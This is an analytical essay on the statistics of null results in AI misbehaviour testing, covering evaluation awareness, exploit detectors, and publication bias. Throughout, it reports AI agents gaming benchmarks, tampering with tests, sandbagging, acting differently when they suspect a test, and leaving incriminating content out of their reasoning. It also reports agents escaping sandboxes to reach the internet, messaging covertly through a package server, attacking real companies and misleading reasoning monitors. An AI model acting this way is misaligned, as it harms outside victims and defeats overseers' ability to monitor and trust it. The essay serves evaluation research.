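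In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how often six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised Codex records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

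The models' behaviour seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it. They heeded the warning in 46.1% of test runs overall, in 61.3% of the runs where they guessed the test's purpose correctly, and in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task. Models that made the second guess presumably took the warning for one of those instructions. These runs also differed in other ways, so the guess may not have caused the behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, the gap had the same direction in all six models, which is enough to reject the assumption that tests always make an agent look better behaved than it is.

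The worst-case formula can take either direction into account. Let B be the upper bound from the test, s the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test, and k its exploit rate when suspicious divided by its rate when unsuspecting. Then

q ≤ B / [(1 − s) + s × k]

For 200 clean runs and s = 96%, the bound on the unsuspecting rate depends almost entirely on k.

| Effect of suspicion on the exploit rate | k | Upper bound when unsuspecting |
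|---|---|---|
| Prevents every exploit | 0 | 37% |
| Divides the rate by five | 0.2 | 6.4% |
| Halves the rate | 0.5 | 2.9% |
| No effect | 1 | 1.5% |
| Doubles the rate | 2 | 0.8% |

Knowing that an agent often suspects a test isn't enough to tell which row applies. A tester can't estimate k from a null result, because the number of recorded exploits is zero whether or not the agent was suspicious. Estimating k requires another experiment, and k may differ between tasks.

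### Two zeros and a disputed claim

In AISI's cybersecurity exercises, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attempted it.

The two zeros probably have different causes. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed an attack, and when it stopped, the reasons in its reasoning were mainly practical obstacles, so it might do more where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack, and mainly reasoned that one would be harmful or outside the task, which looks like restraint. However, the newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the newer models' lower rates to better alignment.

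Anthropic's own tests raise the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the results of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

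The sharpest dispute is over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly on the basis of a null result. OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and planted a forbidden target in the software that ran the test. Sol went after the target in 56% of runs and Astra in none. However, in about half of its runs, Astra's reasoning included discussion of how it would be graded or monitored, so it may have recognised the trap.

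Recognising a test cannot by itself explain the difference, because Sol discussed its grading in nearly all of its runs and often went for the target anyway. One possible explanation, from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that Astra cares about its score as much as Sol did but expects graders to catch more kinds of cheating. Greenblatt nevertheless guesses that Astra is better aligned. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvement came from general techniques that predate this test, and that the test was unlike the tasks used in training. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, thought the model recognised tests too often for its low rates of misbehaviour to be substantial evidence either way.

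A more realistic test produced a smaller improvement. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra voiced suspicion in roughly a tenth of cases, so suspicion is a less likely explanation for this difference. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. As a hypothetical example, if monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often.

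Astra did worse than Sol in the AISI exercises, attacking outsiders in 32% of runs compared with Sol's 7%. Awareness of being tested could explain this result too, since Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, compared with 24% for Sol. It may have attacked because it thought that nobody could be hurt. That would not fully excuse the attacks, because they were outside its instructions and other models have attacked real systems that they took to be simulated. Astra clearly behaves better than Sol in some tests, but supporting the broader claim that it is better aligned would require measuring how its suspicions affect its behavior, and the published results don't include such a measurement.

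### What each remedy can show

More realistic tasks reduce the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test. In the worst case, cutting that share from 96% to 50% would lower the upper bound on the exploit rate among unsuspecting runs from 37% to 3.0%, with the same number of runs. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard. The agent can still recognize these as tests if a simulated tool returns inconsistent answers, and Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that an environment that convinced one generation of models may not convince the next. Testers therefore have to measure suspicion again for each new model. They should also use more than one method, since a fall in stated suspicion may only mean that the model writes less about it.

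Comparing test results with transcripts from deployment can show the direction and size of the bias, as Hsu and Arnesen's study did. This requires a model already in use, a scorer that works equally well on both sets, and real situations that contain a similar loophole, which may be scarce. Before release, developers can compare the test with internal use, or with an earlier model's record if they can justify assuming that the new model reacts to tests in the same way.

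Measurements of a model's internal activity can detect suspicion that the model does not write down, and suppressing that suspicion provides an estimate of k. Suppose the testers in the running example suppressed the agent's suspicion, repeated the 200 runs and again recorded no exploits. The 1.49% bound would then apply to the agent's behaviour when it does not suspect a test, provided the suppression worked and changed nothing else that mattered. They could check the first condition by asking the altered agent to tell tests from real use, and the second by making an equally large change to unrelated features. Outside testers usually can't do any of this because they lack access to the model's internal activity.

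OpenAI also runs auditing agents, which use large amounts of computing power to look for misbehaviour. These audits can find exploits that a fixed test missed. However, *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (РБК-Украина, 2026) explains that the audits' findings depend on the auditors' access and resources, and do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. If an audit finds no exploits, the agent may still have recognised the auditor.

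## Records examined afterwards: missed exploits and real incidents

A test can also miss an exploit that an agent makes no effort to hide. Testers who keep transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did during a run, can review them later. Such reviews have found inflated scores and, in 2026, models that had broken into real organisations' systems months before their developer noticed.

### Two detectors, five exploits

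In 2025 METR picked out suspicious runs in two ways. It looked for implausibly high scores, and it used a language model as a monitor to read transcripts and report anything resembling cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs. When METR tried both on the same set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both found the same two exploits, the monitor alone found two more, and the high-score check alone found one more.

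Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, gives an estimate of how many exploits escaped both methods. The high-score check found three exploits, and the monitor had also found two of those three, which suggests that the monitor catches about two thirds of all exploits. Since it found four, the total should be about

4 × 3 / 2 = 6

or one more than the five that METR knew about.

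This estimate is very rough because the figure of two thirds rests on only three exploits, and the one-sided 95% lower limit on the monitor's detection sensitivity is 14%. Six is also probably too low, because the formula assumes that an exploit missed by one method is no harder than any other for the second method to find. But a failed attempt, which METR also counts, does not produce a high score, and the monitor may miss it too if it is subtle. When METR's staff read every o3 run in three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed exploits, they found far more exploits than the scores had revealed, because many attempts had failed. If Claude's runs contained six further exploits that neither method could detect, the formula would still give six, but the true total would be twelve and the monitor's sensitivity would be one third.

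Missed exploits raise the upper bound. If the scorer catches a share d of exploits and the exploit rate is p, a run produces a recorded exploit with probability d × p. A clean test limits that product, so in the running example

p ≤ 1.49% / d

With d at two thirds, the bound for independent runs is 2.2%, and the bound for runs with a correlation of 0.1 rises from 2.7% to about 4%. With d at its lower limit of 14%, the bound for independent runs would be 11%.

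Testers can estimate d from a positive control, but not from the null result itself, because two detectors that both find nothing give 0 × 0 / 0. Suppose the scorer records 60 exploits by the control, and a second method finds 45, including 30 that the scorer recorded. The scorer's sensitivity is again two thirds, but the lower limit is now 53%, which gives a bound of 2.8% instead of 11%. This works only if the tested agent's exploits would be about as easy to spot as the control's, which is doubtful if the control learned to cheat openly.

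Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs avoids that assumption, but the sample has to be large. In a pilot with METR, OpenAI ran a classifier over the private reasoning behind 2,752 past queries to o3, then gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning did discuss cheating. But even if all 10 random cases were clean, they could only rule out such reasoning in more than 26% of the other 2,737 queries, or about 700.

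### Hidden tests, file checks and model judges

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting exploits in their programming tasks. They withheld up to ten test cases from each problem, expecting an agent that had hard-coded the visible answers to fail the hidden ones. They checked whether the agent had changed or deleted the test files. They also gave a language model the problem and the submitted code, and asked it to judge whether the solution was legitimate.

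On the 145 problems with sound tests, people confirmed five exploits by the three commercial coding agents. Four were hard-coded answers and one was a rewritten test script. The hidden tests were meant to flag any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and they caught at most two of the five. They missed hard-coded solutions that also failed the visible tests, because these looked like ordinary wrong answers. They also missed the rewritten script, because Gemini CLI then submitted a correct program that passed every test. The file check caught the rewritten script but none of the hard-coded answers. It also flagged several runs in which Gemini had only deleted the script after its correct program passed, apparently to tidy up.

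The model judge did best. Across all 154 problems, Codex and Claude Code produced 12 confirmed exploits. GPT-5, as the judge, missed two, both on a problem with a faulty test that it had not seen. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, missed six. GPT-5's sensitivity was therefore about 83%, with a lower limit of 56% if the 12 cases were independent. In the running example, sensitivities of 83% and 56% would give upper bounds of 1.8% and 2.6%, respectively.

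Even 83% may be too high. The researchers reviewed 27 cases closely, most of them because a detector had flagged them, and only spot-checked the rest. An exploit that escaped every detector would probably not be among the 12, so it would not be counted as a miss. Short programming problems are also easy to judge, and Gabor and colleagues note that Zhong and colleagues' judges did substantially worse on the large codebases of SWE-bench. Testers therefore need a separate estimate of sensitivity for each kind of environment.

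Changing the definition of an exploit can affect the measured exploit rate more than changing the detector. Some of Claude Code's programs handled many test cases without solving the general problem, for example by trying every possibility for small inputs and printing a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these heuristic solutions and do not count them as exploits. GPT-5 classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions as exploits under this strict definition, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions were also counted.

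### A government tester rereads its logs

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. In 2025 it built a tool that uses a language model to search transcripts, and ran the tool on logs it had already collected for other purposes. People then checked every successful case of cheating that CAISI reports. Until the review, the scoring software had counted these tasks as solved.

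In Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, an agent must break into a system to obtain a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 instead found the flag or a published walkthrough online in three instances, and o3 did so in one. In CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through a specific known flaw. GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would put the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring software counted this as a success.

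CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In two tasks, o3 copied from a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. In five, o4-mini passed the tests without a real fix, for example by disabling the failing check. CAISI found neither exploit in GPT-5's runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its rate for the two combined.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in CAISI's analysis of guessing on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. All five models on SWE-bench Verified edited test files, which the benchmark restores before scoring. GPT-5's record there is therefore null if testers count successful exploits, but not if they count attempts. The attempts are better evidence of what the agent tends to do, since the benchmark's design made them fail.

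CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases and that its counts are not absolute claims about any model. It also says that spot-checks may not catch infrequent cheating. o3 copied a fix in two of the 498 transcripts, and a reader who checked 50 at random would have had an 81% chance of seeing neither.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well several models could attack software, in sandboxes meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found flaws in Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages, and used it to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research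 model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had already worked out how to generate the flags. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

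OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand but had not found the flaws in Artifactory that the agents later used. The agents' behaviour had already shown problems, however. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident begins in May, when agents in training first left each other notes in Artifactory and then used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. The alert that exposed the break-in came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made it public.

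Counting exploits therefore requires a sixth link beyond the five described at the start, because after a detector catches something, someone has to recognise what it means and pass it on. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that agents were communicating, although other staff had seen it. Someone writing a safety report that week from the leaders' knowledge alone could have stated in good faith that no such behaviour had occurred.

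OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation, and a detector usually does well on the case its designers have just studied.

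Nobody can calculate an exploit rate from the published record. OpenAI searched its past training and test runs but gives no total. Wijk and colleagues report that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Even with an exact number of agents, the 700 could not be counted as independent exploits. Most joined after reading the same board, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was gathering pace soon took part, so the 700 cases are statistically closer to one event than to 700 separate ones.

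The record suggests that exploits concentrate on tasks that models have not solved. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no solution. They made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A test containing only solvable tasks could have produced a null result for the same model. Deployment conditions also differ from test conditions. In an evaluation that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons when it ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions.

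### Anthropic's search through its own transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports on 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude broke into real organisations' systems in six of them. The six runs made up three incidents, because Claude attacked the same company in four of them.

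In each case, the model had to capture a flag from a fictional target. The prompt told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had known about the open connection. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either.

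The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search again found the four known incidents, which by then covered seven runs, but no others as severe.

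| Search | Material searched | Incidents | Runs or agents involved | Share of material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No total published | 1 | About 700 agents | Cannot be calculated |
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 runs | 3 | 6 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, August to September | About 481 million transcripts | 4 | 7 runs | 1 in 69 million |

Anthropic's two shares differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 because the searches covered different material. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from work with no comparable opportunity to attack anyone. The July figure of 0.0043% is more informative, and the usual 95% upper bound on it is 0.0084%. But that bound is too low because four of the six runs came from one environment, and it doesn't account for incidents the search missed. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the connection was open and the agent was struggling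 to reach its intended target, but Anthropic has not published that number.

The larger search is also a kind of null result, since it found no fifth incident. It detected all four known cases, but four out of four gives a lower limit of only 47% on its sensitivity, and Anthropic already knew about those cases when it designed the search. The first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, so the search provides no evidence about agents that exploited loopholes without leaving the sandbox.

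### What an incident establishes

Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, reviewed the early disclosures from both companies and concluded that neither establishes how often such incidents recur. The later reports don't establish it either. The incidents were found because something alarming prompted a search, and a company that never searches has none to report. Anthropic's counts also exclude a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

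A single incident can prove that a behaviour is possible and also expose a gap in earlier tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits. When it built one, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%, but always after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

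The behaviour was thus the usual outcome in the right environment, and it turned up in only one of 23,500 past runs mainly because that situation was rare. At that rate, 200 runs like those in Anthropic's July search would have a 99% chance of containing no such attack. Three runs of the new exercise with Mythos 5 would have had a 99% chance of containing at least one.

Incidents can also be falsely reassuring. In July Anthropic noted that its research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real, and found this somewhat encouraging. Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the same transcript, and most of the new attempts continued the attack. The decision to stop may have been luck. A single run in which the model stops is a null result with a sample size of one, so the upper bound on the rate at which it would continue is 95%.

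The searches also depend on monitors that an agent's own reasoning can mislead. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the incident transcripts. They missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried the company most, because they accepted the model's persistent argument that its surroundings were simulated. Human review might have the same weakness, since Anthropic's first account of the incidents also relied heavily on what the models said they believed. The company now says it should have avoided such strong claims.

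### METR's review of a low-risk finding

These records inform formal judgements about risk. Anthropic's August risk report, which covers February to July 2026, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

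METR's best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

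## Surveys of the literature: which results get published

Estimates of how often agents exploit loopholes have to rely on published studies. If researchers decide what to publish based on the results, which is called publication bias, the literature can mislead even when every study in it is sound. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. Researchers can also report selectively within a single study by leaving out some of the runs or analyses.

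In most fields, null results are less likely to be published than positive ones. In tests for loopholes, publication bias could favour either result. A researcher who studies misbehaviour may get more attention for one striking exploit than for 200 runs without one, while a developer about to release a model benefits more from reporting the runs without exploits. These are hypotheses about incentives, and the evidence for both is indirect.

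### Twenty teams test one agent

Suppose 20 teams each do 100 independent trials on an agent whose true exploit rate is 1%. Each team has a 37% chance of seeing no exploit (0.99^100), so about 7 teams should see none. The other 13 should see about 20 exploits in total.

If only the 7 teams with no exploits publish, readers see 700 clean trials, and the pooled upper bound is 0.43%, less than half the true rate of 1%. Readers would confidently rule out the true rate, because at that rate an unselected set of 700 trials would be clean less than once in a thousand times. If only the other 13 teams publish, readers see 20 exploits in 1,300 trials, a rate of about 1.5%.

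The size of the error depends on the true rate.

| True exploit rate | Teams that see no exploit | Pooled upper bound if only they publish | Pooled rate if only the others publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 18 | 0.17% | about 1% |
| 1% | about 7 | 0.43% | about 1.5% |
| 3% | about 1 | 2.95% | about 3.2% |

A preference for publishing exploits misleads readers most when exploits are rare. A team that runs 100 trials cannot report a rate between zero and 1%, so if only exploits are published, an agent with a true rate of 0.1% appears to exploit loopholes about ten times as often as it does. A preference for publishing clean results misleads most at rates between 0.1% and 3%. It does little harm at 0.1%, where the bound of 0.17% is still correct, or at 3%, where hardly any team has a clean result to publish.

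If all 20 teams published and someone pooled their results, the two preferences would not matter. But people who mostly read developers' reports may see the first group, and people who mostly read research on misbehaviour may see the second.

### Do striking exploits get more attention?

According to *Reproducibility* (2025), negative results are rarely published in AI. The paper lists likely reasons, such as rejection by journals, the time it takes to write up a failure and the few citations such write-ups receive, but these reasons don't show how many results go unpublished.

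*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including reward hacking, deception and self-preservation. Three of the authors judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. Some studies examined several properties, so there were 25 ratings in all. The evidence pointed against the property in only five of the 25, which came from four studies. No study got the top score for whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

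Uuk and colleagues say that null results attract less attention. They chose studies partly for their influence, so they think their sample probably contains too many striking findings.

Twenty positive ratings out of 25 do not prove publication bias, because most sound studies of a property that models really have should find it. Counting studies also hides some null results. Both of the reward-hacking studies count as positive. One, from 2024, trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and in fewer than 1% of trials the models went on to rewrite their own reward function. The other, Palisade's chess experiment, also reported no hacks by two Claude models. Null results are most likely to go unpublished when no model in the study cheats, because a null result for one model is easy to publish when another model in the same paper does cheat.

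Negative findings may also have to meet a higher standard before anyone notices them. Four of the 20 positive ratings included a score of "insufficient", compared with none of the five negative ones, and the only rating to reach the review's highest grade was negative. With only five negative ratings, though, this could easily be chance.

Uuk and colleagues argue that the bias makes their main conclusion safer, since even a sample tilted towards positive findings gave only weak support for loss of control. This is a fair point about the quality of the positive studies, but it doesn't help estimate how often agents misbehave, because that estimate depends on the missing null results.

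Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI argue more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that the field favours dramatic findings. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers recorded impressive signs, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Much of the excitement ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs, and published the negative result.

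Summerfield and colleagues see similar conditions in AI research. Many of the papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors already worried about advanced AI, and the press eagerly reports alarming findings. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA. Accounts often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

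Another criticism is that some studies lack control conditions. Palisade's definition of a hack included unexpected chess moves, which may just have been bad moves. In a well-known sandbagging study, researchers told models to underperform and they did, which could simply show that models follow instructions.

These are good reasons to check how a study counted exploits, but they do not measure publication bias. Summerfield and colleagues did not count unpublished studies, and they acknowledge that many papers in the field use good methods. Estimating a rate requires including the runs in which nothing happened. Some researchers would answer that one anecdote is enough when the possible harm is catastrophic, and it may be enough to justify further investigation.

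Gupta, Nutter and colleagues reach a similar view from the technical side in *Position*, a June 2026 position paper on research into human-like misbehaviour such as deception. They found that many studies of "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely, used only about 50 test questions, some used fewer than 10, and controls were often missing. When they trained a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. So if 6% of a model's answers are misaligned after harmful training, researchers can't attribute all of them to the harm in the training data.

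Evidence that a behaviour occurs is different from evidence that it has harmful effects and from evidence of what causes it. A sandbox test in which an agent exploits no loopholes is evidence about its behaviour in that setting, but a claim that the agent has no disposition to cheat also requires evidence about causes.

Gupta and colleagues also consider the objection that demands for more evidence have delayed action before, as with tobacco. They reply that early evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation as long as nobody presents it as settled. By the same reasoning, researchers should publish a preliminary null result and state its limits instead of waiting until it is conclusive.

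### Do developers favour clean results?

Developers' reports often leave out details that readers need. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. It was in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts.

Even that figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the 4 is a count of prompts. If the other 324 prompts produced no harmful responses, the share of harmful responses, which is the rate that matters to users, could be anywhere from 0.24% (one for each flagged prompt) to 1.2% (all five). None of the nine documents gave the information needed to correct for clustering.

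Incomplete reporting is common in safety benchmarks too. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals. Using a proportion is fine in itself, since an exploit rate is one, but a "0%" reported alone could come from 20 runs, with an upper bound of 14%, or from 20,000, with an upper bound of 0.015%.

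Of the benchmarks surveyed, 81% tested only for risks defined in advance, and just 34% stated which risks they left out, so readers may think a clean score covers more risks than it does.

Neither review shows that developers hide bad results. Selective reporting could explain the missing denominators, but so could haste or the lack of an agreed format. Developers also publish some results that embarrass them. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims had not noticed, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection. These disclosures suggest that the companies don't publish only good news, although outsiders can't tell what else the companies found.

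Independent checks would help, but they may be rare even in academic work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but only one met the study's standard for complete reporting. The sample is small, and finding no independent checks in ten papers is consistent with a true share as high as 28%. Navaie also coded the papers alone.

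### Selection inside one study

Researchers can bias a result without suppressing a whole study. Suppose an agent exploits a loophole in 6 of 200 runs (3%), and all six exploits occur in three of the ten environments.

The testers might drop the other seven environments because the agent exploited no loopholes in them. The rate would then be 6 in 60, or 10%. Testers have good reason to drop some environments, such as those whose loopholes don't work, but they should choose which to drop using a positive control's results, not the tested agent's.

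Alternatively, they might treat the three loopholes as bugs, patch them and repeat those 60 runs. If the final count is zero in 200, the upper bound of 1.49% is correct for the patched environments, but the testers have closed the only loopholes the agent used.

When testers stop also affects the rate they report. If researchers run an agent until it first exploits a loophole, then report one exploit in that number of runs, a true rate of 1% will be reported as 4.7% on average, because an early exploit produces a very high figure. Testers who want a null result can instead make a small change after each batch that contains an exploit, start again, and report only the first batch without one. Zero exploits in a single batch of 200 runs gives a 95% upper bound of 1.49%, because an agent with that true rate has a 5% chance of producing such a batch. Over five batches, its chance of producing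 at least one exploit-free batch rises to 23%, so the bound's actual confidence is 77%.

A developer can also bring the count to zero by training an agent on the ten environments, or on close copies, until the exploits stop. The agent may then have learned only to leave those particular loopholes alone. That is why it mattered in the dispute over Astra whether OpenAI's test resembled the tasks used in training. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets private so that developers cannot train on them.

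Researchers can also choose a scoring method after seeing the results. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of model outputs with different judges and cut-offs, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and listed 29 choices that could affect the analysis. Replacing the model judge with a simple keyword rule would have changed four of five exploratory findings, and reversed some of them. A researcher who tries several scorers and reports only one can raise or lower the reported rate from the same runs.

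### Why collections of exploits have no denominator

Collections of surprising AI behaviour are selective by design. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 accounts covering the work of more than 100 researchers, including 16 told for the first time by the scientists involved. In one, an agent playing a video game sought out in-game drug-induced hallucinations to feign success. The collection concentrates on surprises that came up during other research and mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

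This makes the accounts stronger evidence that exploits arise without anyone trying to produce them. Testers can also learn from them what kinds of loopholes to look for. But nobody knows how many experiments the 26 accounts came from, because researchers remember the agent that feigned success and have no reason to write down the thousands of runs in which an agent played normally. The rate would be 1% if the accounts came from 2,600 comparable experiments, and one in a million if they came from 26 million.

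Adding more accounts does not solve this, because each new one is included for the same reason. Dharna and colleagues draw their accounts from many areas of machine learning and conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. A collection like theirs can't establish how common the behaviour is, though their conclusion may be right.

### Preregistration and registries

Researchers preregister a study by recording its plan, including how they will analyse the results, before they collect the data. If the plan is public, readers can check whether the researchers later dropped environments or changed the definition of an exploit. Readers can also use a registry of such plans to find studies that were never published.

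In the 20-team example, suppose that a registry lists all 20 tests, but only the 7 teams with clean results publish. Readers who assume that the other 13 saw exploits can solve (1 − p)^100 = 7/20 and get a rate of 1.04%, very close to the true 1%. But some teams may not have published because they ran out of money. If five of the 13 never finished their tests, the correct fraction is 7/15, and the estimate falls to 0.76%. Both estimates are still much closer to the true rate than any a reader could get from the 7 published studies alone.

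*Preregistration Templates Special Issue Editorial* (Mellor et al.) cites studies from other fields that link preregistration to more reporting of null results. This may be partly because researchers who preregister are already more willing to publish null results. In *The state of null results*, a Springer Nature survey of researchers, 85% thought it important to share null results, but only 30% of those who had obtained some had submitted them to a journal.

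Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The field does not seem to have its own registry, although Gringras and Navaie both registered their studies on the Open Science Framework, a general-purpose site. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* (*Aaron Scher's Shortform*), Scher proposed a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. Scher ended up doubtful, because a registry only works if most researchers use it, and few will spend time writing up null results for a journal that their colleagues don't respect. The journal announced in *An alignment journal coming soon* might not fill the gap soon, since it plans to lean towards conceptual and theoretical work at first.

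*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that existing conferences and journals ask authors whether they preregistered, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tried. The second question is especially useful for agents, because a team can run dozens of configurations privately and then register the one that gave the result it wanted. The paper also mentions Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. This removes the journal's reason to prefer exploits to null results, or the reverse.

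Reporting standards have begun to include similar requirements. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether an evaluation's developers publicly fixed in advance their criteria for selecting and excluding tasks. Doing so would make it visible if they later dropped environments where agents exploited nothing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state what result would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party suits loophole tests, because a public description of the loopholes could end up in a model's training data.

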